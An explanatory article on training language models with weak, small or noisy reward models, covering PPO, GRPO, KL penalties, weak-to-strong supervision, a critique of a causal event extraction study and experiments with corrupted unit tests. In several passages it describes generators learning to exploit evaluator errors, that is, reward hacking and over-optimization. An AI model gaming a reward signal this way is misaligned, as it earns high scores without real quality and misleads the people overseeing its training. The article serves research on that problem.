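# Training generative models with weak or imperfect reward models

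## Reward models and the ways in which one can be weak

A reward model is a program, usually a language model itself, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses. Developers use these numbers to train a second model, the generator (called the "policy" in the reinforcement-learning literature). The generator produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the generator to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary, though most people can tell which of two answers is better. A training run produces far more responses than people could read, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the rest.

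The reward model is therefore a stand-in, and it will sometimes be wrong. It may be small, trained on few examples, or used to score a different kind of text from the kind it learned from. Researchers disagree about how much its errors matter. Some think training tolerates many of them, while others think the generator learns to exploit them. Still others think that when a poor reward works, it does so only by bringing out abilities the generator already had.

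An evaluator is any model or program that judges outputs. A verifier is an evaluator that marks an answer right or wrong, whether by applying a rule, running tests or asking a model. The reference evaluator is the judge that experimenters trust to measure real quality. It can be people, known answers or sometimes a much larger model.

### From labels to scores

The simplest label is a verdict: this response is valid, that one is not. To learn from verdicts, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number $z$ in place of a next word. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes that number into a probability $p$ that the response is valid. With a label $c$ of 1 for valid and 0 for invalid, training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

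$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

A valid response that gets $p = 0.9$ has a loss of 0.11. The same response at $p = 0.1$ has a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate training. Lambert (2025) calls models of this type outcome reward models in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The usual version makes a prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word), and each prediction is trained to match the verdict on the final answer, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as fully correct.

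Many qualities have no right answer, and there people compare. A labeler sees two responses to a prompt $x$ and picks the better, $y^+$, over the worse, $y^-$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns the scores $r(x,y)$ into a probability that the labeler would choose as she did:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

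If the reward model gives the preferred response a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeler had preferred the lower-scored response, the loss would have been 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself.

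The reward-model dataset for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), held about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The number of pairs therefore overstates how much human judgement a reward model has learned from.

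Static accuracy is the share of cases in a fixed test set on which an evaluator agrees with the reference labels. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers they had never seen with 69.6%. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward models probably could not have scored much higher.

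### From scores to a trained generator

The standard objective for the generator is expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right].$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator now gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability given by a frozen copy from before the training. The log-ratio averaged over the generator's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is why the term is called a "KL penalty". The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made a response twenty times as likely, the penalty on that response is $0.1 \times \log 20$, or about 0.3 points of reward.

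When training maximizes reward minus a KL penalty weighted by $\beta$, the optimal odds of one response over another equal their starting odds times $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, an evaluator that overrates a response by 0.3 therefore multiplies its odds against a correctly scored response by about twenty. A larger $\beta$ reduces the effect of such errors but also limits how much the generator can learn from correct scores. InstructGPT's training included this penalty to limit over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while quality under the reference evaluator falls.

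Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the algorithm they used to climb this objective. It works in rounds:

1. The generator writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. A value function, which is a further copy of the language model, predicts the reward to be expected at each token. The advantage $A$ is the amount by which the outcome beat that prediction.
3. The optimizer raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

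The third step has a brake. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated generator divided by its probability when the batch was written. PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) uses clipping to prevent excessively large updates. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good token that started at a probability of 0.10 earns no further credit once it passes 0.12. The clip limits each round but not the whole run, because the next round measures change from the new probability. Over hundreds of rounds, a generator can move far from its starting point, and only the KL penalty discourages this.

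Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project, does away with the value function. The generator writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group supplies its own yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage. In an example with four responses to a mathematics problem, only the first is correct, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The standard deviation is calculated with the group size as the divisor, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025).

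| What the verifier does | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Judges all four correctly | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Also accepts the second, wrong response | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Rejects the one correct response | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Gets every verdict backwards | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |

A single false positive pushes the generator toward a wrong answer just as strongly as toward the right one. A single false negative gives every response in the group the same reward, so the generator learns nothing from that group. Researchers track the two kinds of error through the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, which are the shares of correct and of incorrect responses that an evaluator accepts. Each advantage in the last row is the negative of its value in the first row. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán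 and Athalye, 2026) uses this property in its analysis of noisy training.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives an accepted response a larger advantage the rarer acceptance is within its group. One acceptance among four has an advantage of 1.73, and one among sixteen has an advantage of 3.87. This is useful on a hard problem if the lone success is real, but a weak evaluator may also accept a wrong response to a problem the generator cannot solve at all, and that mistake gets the same large advantage.

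The original GRPO loss includes a KL penalty, but many implementations set its coefficient to zero, as *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes. Lambert gives two reasons: training runs for reasoning models grew longer, and their rewards, such as checks of a final answer, were less prone to over-optimization. The second reason does not apply to a learned reward model that is often wrong, so copying a recipe from mathematics training can remove the main safeguard against over-optimizing a weak reward model.

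Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its Bradley-Terry loss replaces the reward model's score with $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the KL penalty. Online DPO samples new pairs from the current generator during training and uses an evaluator to pick the winner of each, so the evaluator's quality matters again.

### Four senses of "weak"

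Papers on weak evaluators use the word for at least four different things.

An evaluator can be smaller than the generator it trains. InstructGPT's generators had up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while every reward model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* had 6 billion. The smaller size had advantages, because it saved a lot of compute and the researchers found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

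A reward model can also be weak because it learned from few labels. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used 2,835 examples with human feedback to train reward models for long-form question answering, less than a tenth of the number of prompts used for InstructGPT. No threshold separates few from many, and a narrow task needs fewer labels than a general assistant does.

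A reward model can also be weak because it was trained on different data from the data it has to judge. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) train reward models on one dataset of helpfulness judgements and test them on others with different prompts, response styles and annotator instructions. A special case is training on easy examples, which a supervisor can label reliably, in the hope that the model generalizes to hard ones. A reward model with this weakness may still be large, trained on many labels and excellent on test data from its own dataset.

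Last, an evaluator can be noisy, meaning that some of its verdicts are wrong. The pattern of the errors matters as much as the rate. Plesner and colleagues flip the results of unit tests at random and redraw the errors each time a problem recurs. Such errors tend to cancel over many encounters. Real verifiers make systematic errors. For example, one that compares strings will always reject $\frac{1}{e^2} - \frac{1}{6}$ when the answer key has $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$, though the two are equal. Repetition does not cancel systematic errors, and a generator can learn to produce a wrong answer that a verifier accepts every time.

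The first three senses of "weak" describe how an evaluator was made, and the fourth describes how it behaves. Small size, few labels and training data from another source usually lead to errors, but we cannot infer the number or pattern of those errors from their cause. A result about an evaluator whose judgments are flipped at random is therefore poor evidence about a small reward model, even if both have the same error rate.

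### Why anyone would weaken an evaluator on purpose

One reason to use a weak reward model is to save money. Human labels are expensive, and a reward model has to score every response in a training run, so a team with a good large evaluator may still want to know how little it can spend on evaluation. The team then needs to find out how much quality the cheaper evaluator loses, and it can always check against the better one.

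The other motive is to practice supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) worry that future models will do things people cannot judge, such as writing a million lines of intricate code. People would then be the weak evaluators, with nobody better to check them. Since such models did not yet exist, the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the more capable system. Training a stronger model on labels or feedback from a weaker one is called weak-to-strong supervision. These experiments are informative only to the extent that small models make the same kinds of mistakes as people, and Burns and colleagues concede that small models may not.

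### Two experiments that are easy to confuse

In one experiment, Plesner and colleagues use a weak reward model with 4 billion parameters to train a strong generator with 8 billion. The reward model scores the programs that the generator writes. Training on these scores changes the generator, which may then write kinds of programs that the reward model has not seen before. The training succeeds if the programs improve according to the reference evaluator, which in this case runs the actual tests.

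In the other experiment, weak labels train a strong classifier or reward model. Le and colleagues use a reward model with about one billion parameters to label a fixed set of response pairs, then train an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those labels. The weak model labels the pairs once, before the student's training begins, and success means higher accuracy on a test set. No model in this set-up generates text to earn a high reward.

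The difference affects whether errors get exploited. A student trained on fixed labels may copy its supervisor's mistakes, but its training doesn't search for more of them. A generator under reinforcement learning keeps sampling new responses, and the optimizer reinforces whichever ones score well, including those that score well by mistake. Good results with fixed labels therefore don't show whether the same weak supervisor could safely train a generator. The two experiments can also be chained, with weak labels used to train a strong reward model that then trains a generator, but each step needs to be tested separately.

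Studies of weak labels usually report the performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced. It is calculated from three scores on the same test: those of the weak supervisor, the strong student trained on the supervisor's labels, and a ceiling model, which is the same strong model trained on true labels.

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

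If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80, the PGR is $10/20 = 0.5$, so the student has recovered half of the gain that true labels would have given. A PGR of 0 means the student matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels were as good for training as true ones. The PGR is negative if the student scores below its supervisor.

PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. Supervisor, student and ceiling scores of 60, 61 and 62 also give 0.5, and when the supervisor nearly matches the ceiling, PGR becomes meaningless. Le and colleagues report one PGR of 1,537.5%. A gain of 1.23 points over a gap of 0.08 would produce exactly that figure, so it doesn't indicate a fifteenfold success. They also report the plain difference between student and supervisor, which is safer to use when the gap is small.

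PGR cannot be applied without modification to experiments in which a weak reward model trains a generator. A reward model that only scores programs does not write them, so it has no writing performance to use as the "weak" term in the formula. A natural substitute is to use the generator's quality before training as the lower endpoint and its quality after training with the reference evaluator as the upper endpoint. The resulting fraction measures how much of the benefit of training remains when the evaluator is weak, and it should not be reported in the same column as a PGR from a labeling experiment.

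## A study of a small evaluator that trains a causal event extractor

In *Weak Reward Model Transforms Generative Models into Robust Causal Event Extraction Systems*, da Silva, Yan and colleagues (2024) used a much smaller reward model to train a language model to find causes and effects in text. They report that the reward model agrees with people about 94% of the time and works on datasets it wasn't trained on, that training with it improves the generator, and that half of the human labels are enough to build it. The experiment is small enough to check in detail.

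### The task and the human labels

Causal event extraction means copying from a text the words that state a cause and the words that state its effect. In a passage of financial commentary about Harley, for example, a human annotator marked "Harley refocuses its efforts on more profitable markets" as the cause and "The firm's gross margin is set to stabilize" as the effect. This human answer is called the gold extraction. It leaves out the passage's forecast that the margin will settle around 32% in 2029.

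The strictest way to score an extractor is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the gold extraction. This can reject valid answers, because it is often unclear exactly where a cause or effect begins and ends. In another example, the gold cause is "the incorporation of crack spread futures curves despite a recent uptick". An extractor left out the last four words and inserted the word "poor", and people still judged its answer valid. Token F1 is a softer measure that gives credit for partial overlap. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the output's words that are in the gold extraction, and recall, the share of the gold extraction's words that are in the output. An output can score well on F1 despite missing a phrase, but it can also score well with a wrong number. One output gave a company's target share price as $9.50 instead of the $75.00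 in the text, and nearly all its other words were right.

So da Silva and colleagues had people judge extractions from GPT-3.5, which saw ten worked examples in its prompt, and from FLAN-T5, an open Google language model they had fine-tuned on the task. They discarded outputs identical to the gold extraction, since those didn't need judging. Annotators saw the source text, the gold extraction and the model's output, and marked the output valid only if both cause and effect were right. The instructions allowed different wording as long as the words came from the source text. The answer containing "poor" should have failed, because the word isn't in the source sentence, so the annotators seem to have been more lenient than their instructions.

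The labels cover three datasets. The main one is FCR, which comes from *Towards Fine-grained Causal Reasoning and QA* and holds about 25,000 hand-labeled cause-effect pairs. FinCausal consists of financial documents, and SCITE is a small set with causes and effects of about two words each. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between annotators, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.75 on FCR, 0.84 on SCITE and 0.51 on FinCausal. Da Silva and colleagues call this a good level of agreement on all three, which overstates the result for FinCausal. They don't report how many verdicts they collected, so a claim to have saved half of them doesn't show how much labeling was avoided.

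### An evaluator that sees the answer

The evaluator is DeBERTa-v3-xsmall, the smallest version of a language model for reading and classifying text. It takes the source text, the gold extraction and the generator's output, and classifies the output as valid or invalid. The researchers trained it on human verdicts on outputs from the training set and tested it on outputs from the development set, which is kept apart for checking models. The figures below are percentages of agreement with people on FCR.

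| Evaluator | On FLAN-T5's outputs | On GPT-3.5's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.60 | 72.04 |
| GPT-3.5, one verdict | 64.85 | 35.88 |
| GPT-3.5, with self-consistency | 85.58 | 77.92 |
| DeBERTa without the gold extraction | 65.03 | 35.98 |
| DeBERTa without the source text | 92.51 | 82.47 |
| DeBERTa with both | 94.08 | 86.26 |

The evaluator's agreement with people falls by 29 points on FLAN-T5's outputs and 50 points on GPT-3.5's without the gold extraction, but by only 2 and 4 points without the source text. The evaluator therefore mostly judges whether two short pieces of text mean the same thing, which is much easier than finding the cause and effect. This probably explains why such a small model is good enough and why larger versions of DeBERTa were not significantly better.

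The evaluator disagrees with people on 13.7% of GPT-3.5's outputs and 5.9% of FLAN-T5's, even though its training data included both. Its accuracy thus depends on which model wrote the text, so the 94% figure applies only at the start of reinforcement learning. Nobody measured the evaluator's accuracy again at the end.

The paper overstates some of its results for this evaluator. The introduction reports a "0.94 correlation" with human evaluation, but 94.08% is the rate of agreement. The Pearson correlation, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one, is 0.87 on FLAN-T5's outputs and 0.73 on GPT-3.5's. Token F1, a simple measure of word overlap, correlates with human verdicts at 0.81 and 0.66, so the learned evaluator is better, but by less than the paper's dismissal of older metrics suggests.

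The reported 55.60% agreement between exact match and people is also puzzlingly low, and the paper does not explain it. In the later experiments, 54.13% of the fine-tuned FLAN-T5's outputs match the gold extraction exactly, and the evaluator accepts a further 10.29%. If every identical output counts as valid, exact match and the evaluator disagree on about a tenth of outputs. Since the evaluator agrees with people 94% of the time, exact match should agree with them at least 83% of the time. Exact match is certainly too strict, but the later figures suggest that it errs on perhaps one output in ten, not nearly half.

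GPT-3.5 did badly with a single verdict and much better with self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common one. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these results are poor evidence of how well a current model would judge.

### Carrying the evaluator to other datasets

Da Silva and colleagues trained a second evaluator on FinCausal and tested both evaluators on all three datasets. They did not train one on SCITE because it was too small.

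| Evaluator trained on | Agreement on FCR | Agreement on FinCausal | Agreement on SCITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCR | 94.08 | 92.04 | 96.86 |
| FinCausal | 73.57 | 91.58 | 88.48 |

The FCR evaluator does slightly better on FinCausal than the evaluator trained on FinCausal, so a team with FCR labels would have gained nothing by labeling FinCausal as well. Transfer fails in the other direction, with the FinCausal evaluator disagreeing with people on more than a quarter of FCR outputs. FCR has 19,892 training examples and FinCausal has 3,397, and FinCausal's annotators agreed with each other less. The experiment can't separate the effect of more labels from that of cleaner labels or more varied text.

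Raw agreement also overstates an evaluator's skill when most outputs are valid. On SCITE, the FCR evaluator accepts about 91% of the fine-tuned generator's outputs. If those judgments are nearly always right, a program that accepted everything would agree with people on roughly 90% of outputs. The FCR evaluator's 96.86% agreement is a real improvement on that baseline, though less impressive than it looks, and the FinCausal evaluator's 88.48% may be no improvement. The FCR dataset is the harder test because only around two-thirds of the outputs on it are valid.

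All three datasets have the same task and format, and the evaluator always compares the output with a gold extraction. Transfer between them is therefore a milder shift than those Le and colleagues later studied.

### Training the extractor

The generator is FLAN-T5-Large. The researchers first fine-tuned it to reproduce gold extractions, then trained it with PPO and a KL penalty for one pass through the data. The FCR evaluator supplied the reward on all three datasets, so the results on FinCausal and SCITE depend on both how well the evaluator transfers and how well the training works.

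During training, some batches of outputs changed the generator so much that its weights became infinite or its output was no longer recognizable as an extraction. The researchers therefore skipped every batch with a KL divergence above 2, which meant fewer updates. They describe the trained models as "highly sensitive to the hyperparameters", the settings that developers choose before a run.

The paper's main measure of success, "Human Proximal", is the percentage of outputs that the FCR evaluator accepts. The table shows it before and after reinforcement learning, next to exact match. The last column is the difference between Human Proximal and exact match, which da Silva and colleagues use to measure how many outputs are correct but worded differently from the gold extraction.

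| Dataset | Accepted by the evaluator | Exact match | Accepted but not identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCR | 64.42 → 68.29 | 54.13 → 55.58 | 10.29 → 12.71 |
| FinCausal | 81.12 → 84.40 | 66.61 → 64.74 | 14.51 → 19.66 |
| SCITE | 90.58 → 92.67 | 87.43 → 93.98 | 3.15 → −1.31 |

The paper summarizes the first column as an average improvement of 4%, which is relative to the starting scores. The absolute gains are 3.87, 3.28 and 2.09 percentage points, or about 3.1 on average.

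The negative number for SCITE is more likely a misprint than a sign that the evaluator rejected some outputs identical to the gold extraction. SCITE has 191 development examples and no test set, and no whole number of outputs out of 191 gives 93.98%. The number of accepted outputs on SCITE rose only from 173 to 177, which could easily be chance.

The acceptance scores on FCR and FinCausal also correspond to whole numbers of outputs on the development sets but not on the test sets, which suggests that they were measured on the development sets. If the researchers also used those examples to choose their settings, as is usual, the results will somewhat overstate performance, especially for a method so sensitive to its settings. In decoding, the fine-tuned models picked the most probable word at each step, while the reinforcement-learning models used a search over two candidate outputs with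 some random sampling. If these settings also applied in the final evaluation, part of the gain may come from the search.

### When the reward model is also the examiner

The same evaluator rewarded the generator during training and judged it afterward. No human judged the outputs of the reinforcement-learning models. In machine translation, *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) uses the term "metric interference" for the problem of optimizing and evaluating a system with the same metric, which makes the scores too high. Training favors outputs that the metric overrates, so evaluating with that metric counts those errors as improvements.

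This is a serious worry because the gain on FCR is only 3.87 points, and the evaluator already disagreed with people on 5.92% of FLAN-T5's FCR outputs before reinforcement learning. In principle, a modest increase in wrongly accepted outputs could account for the whole gain.

The usual remedy is to optimize with one metric and evaluate with others. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) is a good example, which used a single metric to choose among candidate translations, then evaluated the chosen ones with five other metrics and, for English to Japanese, with human judges. Da Silva and colleagues did report exact match and token overlap, which allow a partial check because they don't depend on the learned evaluator.

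On FCR, exact match rose by 1.45 points. An error by the evaluator can't produce an exact match, so this part of the gain is real. The other 2.42 points come from outputs that only the evaluator judged correct. Token F1 rose too, but the recall and F1 columns appear to be swapped in the printed table's rows for the fine-tuned generator and reinforcement learning. For the fine-tuned generator, the table lists a precision of 80.02, a recall of 80.48 and an F1 of 80.96, but F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can't be higher than both. Swapping the last two figures resolves this, since the harmonic mean of 80.02 and 80.96 is 80.49. The same swap fits the reinforcement learning row. The true F1 therefore probably rose from 80.48 to 82.03, a gain of about a point and a half, compared with a quarter of a point in the printed column.

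The results on FinCausal are more mixed. Exact match fell by almost two points while the evaluator's acceptance rate rose by more than three, as one would expect if the generator were learning to exploit the evaluator's errors. The training setup also left more room for this on FinCausal, where the starting KL coefficient was 0.05, compared with 0.4 on FCR. By the formula for the optimal odds, an output overrated by 0.3 gains a factor of about 400 on FinCausal and about 2 on FCR, though a single pass of training would get nowhere near that optimum. But token F1 on FinCausal rose by about ten points, and a generator can only raise that figure by getting closer to the gold extractions. Most likely, the extractions got better overall while the generator became less exact about span boundaries, which the evaluator's rewards had treated as unimportant.

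The circular measure weakens another of the paper's comparisons even more. Da Silva and colleagues compared their reward model with an entailment model, which checks whether the extraction follows logically from the source text, and with SentenceTransformer, which turns the output and the gold extraction into vectors and measures how close they are. The generator trained with their own evaluator came out best on all three datasets, but that same evaluator scored the results. A generator should score higher on the evaluator it was trained with than generators trained with something else, even if all three are equally good. The comparison needed human judgments or at least a fourth metric.

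### Labeling the rest by machine

Human verdicts are the expensive part of this method, so da Silva and colleagues tried to manage with fewer of them. Their procedure is a form of self-training, in which a model labels data for its own successor:

1. Take a random share of the human verdicts, for example half, and train a DeBERTa evaluator on them.
2. Let this evaluator classify the remaining outputs as valid or invalid, ignoring the human verdicts on them.
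3. Within each of the two classes, rank the outputs by the evaluator's confidence and keep the top 75%.
4. Add these machine-labeled outputs to the human-labeled half, and train a new DeBERTa evaluator on the combined set.

With 1,000 verdicts, the first evaluator would learn from 500. If it then classified 300 of the others as valid and 200 as invalid, the filter would keep 225 and 150, respectively, and the final evaluator would learn from 875 examples, 500 of them labeled by people. The filter keeps the same fraction of each class, so any imbalance between them stays, although the paper describes the filter as producing equal numbers of valid and invalid labels.

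The third step matters because a model can't learn much from its own labels. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) warns that training on all the machine labels would yield a model no better than the one that produced them. *SURF* (2022), which applies the idea to learning rewards from human preferences, adds that low-confidence labels are often wrong and can degrade training badly. Both methods keep only labels above a fixed confidence threshold. Da Silva and colleagues instead keep the most confident three-quarters, however high or low the evaluator's confidence is overall. Neither kind of filter catches errors that the evaluator makes confidently. If the first evaluator has learned to ignore numbers, the second will learn to ignore them too.

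The researchers used the resulting evaluators to train the generator on FCR. The table gives percentages, with F1 in the corrected order.

| Labels behind the reward model | Accepted by the full FCR evaluator | Accepted but not identical | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 64.42 | 10.29 | 80.48 |
| All human labels | 68.29 | 12.71 | 82.03 |
| 30% human, plus machine labels | 68.37 | 12.63 | 82.18 |
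| 50% human, plus machine labels | 68.86 | 13.07 | 82.09 |
| 80% human, plus machine labels | 67.41 | 11.60 | 81.72 |

The 50% version scores 0.57 points above the version with all the labels, a difference of 14 outputs out of 2,482. A percentage near 68 on that many outputs has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the two scores are statistically indistinguishable. The ranking also suggests noise, since the reward model with 80% human labels did worst and the one with 30% did about as well as the full one. Half the labels seem to be enough, and 30% might be too.

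It is less clear that the machine labels contributed anything. The obvious control is a generator trained with an evaluator that learned from half the human labels and nothing else, and da Silva and colleagues don't report one. They do report that an evaluator's agreement with people drops only a little as they shrink its training set. Perhaps FCR simply had more labels than the evaluator needed, in which case one could skip the second, third and fourth steps and save the same amount of human work. (Another way to save labels is to have a different model supply the judgements, which raises problems of its own.)

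These runs also help test for metric interference. In the last three rows, one evaluator gave the rewards and another, trained on all the human labels, scored the generators. If the generator in the second row had learned to exploit quirks of the full evaluator, it should score higher with that evaluator than generators that never trained against it, but it doesn't. This is decent evidence that the generator did little to exploit errors specific to one evaluator, as one might expect from a single pass of training with the largest KL jumps removed. The comparison can't rule out exploitation of errors that all the evaluators share, and they have the same architecture and learned from overlapping sets of labels.

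### How weak was this evaluator?

The evaluator is clearly weak in size, since it is the smallest model in its family and trains a larger one. On FinCausal and SCITE, it is also weak because it learned from other data. The self-trained versions used fewer human labels, though the absolute number is unknown.

The evaluator agrees with people on 94% of outputs, which makes it accurate, so the results on FCR are not evidence that training tolerates a poor reward. In the paper's self-training, the model that produces the labels and the model that learns from them are both DeBERTa-v3-xsmall, so the student is no stronger a model than its supervisor, although the paper calls the method "weak-to-strong".

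The evaluator also sees the correct answer to every training example, an advantage over the generator that a human supervisor of a more capable system would lack. The introduction presents the method as reducing reliance on both human evaluation and gold references, but it reduces only the number of human verdicts needed. Each reward still requires a gold extraction written by hand, and da Silva and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the evaluator performs poorly without one. A team with only raw text therefore could not use this reward model for training.

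## The view that an evaluator with errors is good enough

The causal event extractor had an accurate evaluator, but some researchers think that training can also succeed with a much less accurate one. No verifier is perfect, even in mathematics and programming, and models still learn from them. Reinforcement learning compares many responses to each of many problems, so random errors tend to cancel out while the preference for correct answers accumulates. On this view, training with a mediocre evaluator needs more computing time but lowers the model's final quality only a little, so a developer who can't get a better evaluator can often train for longer instead.

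### Why the average reward still favors correct answers

Take a verifier that gives a reward of 1 to the answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. The expected reward of a correct answer is then the true-positive rate (TPR), and the expected reward of a wrong answer is the false-positive rate (FPR), so

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{wrong}] = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = J.$$

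*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on Youden's index, the rate at which a verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The index is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. The analysis assumes that errors are independent, which here means that an answer's chance of acceptance depends only on whether it is correct.

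Suppose a generator gets 5% of its answers right, and the verifier has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.3. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 40 of the 50 correct ones and 285 of the 950 wrong ones. So 285 of the 325 rewarded answers, or about 88%, are wrong.

GRPO can push a generator toward correct answers even when most of the answers the evaluator accepts are wrong, because it scores each answer against the group average. Suppose the evaluator accepts 40 of 50 correct answers and 285 of 950 wrong ones. The average reward is then about 0.325, so an accepted answer gets +0.675 and a rejected one gets −0.325. (Dividing by the standard deviation rescales both by the same factor.) The accepted wrong answers push the generator toward wrong answers by a total of 192, but the rejected wrong answers push it away by 216. Among the correct answers, the acceptances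 contribute 27 and the rejections subtract 3. The net push is about 24 toward correct answers and 24 away from wrong ones.

The problem also shrinks as training works. Once half of the generator's answers are correct, only 27% of the rewarded ones are wrong.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a verifier can train a generator. The verifier in the example judges 70.5% of the answers correctly. A verifier that rejected everything would judge 95% of them correctly, but its $J$ would be zero and the generator would learn nothing.

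### Flipping a whole group

Errors can also affect a whole group of responses at once. Plesner and colleagues analyze the case where, with probability $p$, every reward $r_i$ in a group becomes $1 - r_i$. This flip changes the sign of each response's distance from the group mean but leaves the standard deviation the same, so each advantage $A_i$ becomes $-A_i$, as in the earlier example of a verifier that got every verdict backwards.

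The expected advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i'] = (1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i.$$

At $p = 0.2$ the generator gets 60% of the clean signal on average, and at $p = 0.4$ it gets 20%. This agrees with the rate-difference argument, because a verifier that flips its verdicts with probability $p$ has a true-positive rate of $1-p$ and a false-positive rate of $p$, so $J$ is $1-2p$.

The average update points in the right direction for any $p$ below one half, but individual updates still vary. A flip multiplies a group's advantages by −1, and the multiplier has variance $4p(1-p)$. To keep this variation equally small relative to the signal, training must average over a number of groups proportional to $4p(1-p)/(1-2p)^2$. That ratio is 1.8 at $p = 0.2$, 5.3 at $p = 0.3$ and 24 at $p = 0.4$, so the harm from noise should rise slowly at first and then steeply. The calculation leaves out clipping and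 the optimizer's rescaling of updates, so it can't predict actual losses.

### What happened when researchers corrupted unit tests

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write short Python programs. They used 374 problems from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) for training and 90 for validation, each with three unit tests. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and the reward for each program was the share of tests it passed. The researchers corrupted the test results during training but used the true results to evaluate the trained models.

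The table shows scores under whole-group flips, averaged over two fixed points late in training and over three to six runs per row.

| Noise rate | Score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
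| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The observed loss stays within one point through 20% noise and reaches about two points at 30%. The intervals are wide, so the true loss at 20% could exceed one point. But the untrained model scored 0.487, so clean training gained about 40 points, and even a loss of 2.9 points would leave 93% of that gain. We would expect the steep fall at 40% from the calculation about averaging. The intervals cover only the variation between training runs, so a different set of 90 problems might give different results.

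Part of the gain came from a signal that the researchers never corrupted, a penalty of −0.25 for any response without a code block. Early responses often ran out of space before giving an answer, so this penalty alone could teach the generator something useful. At 50% noise the test results carry no information on average, yet the best checkpoints averaged 0.599, well above the untrained model. (Some models also improve when their rewards are purely random, which needs a separate explanation.) The experiment therefore probably overstates how well a generator can learn to write correct programs from noisy judgments of correctness.

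Whole-group flips also seem to be a mild kind of noise. Plesner and colleagues compared four error patterns at a 10% error rate, using Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, another open model. The scores below come from each run's best checkpoint.

| What each error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for every program in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
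| All the results of one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
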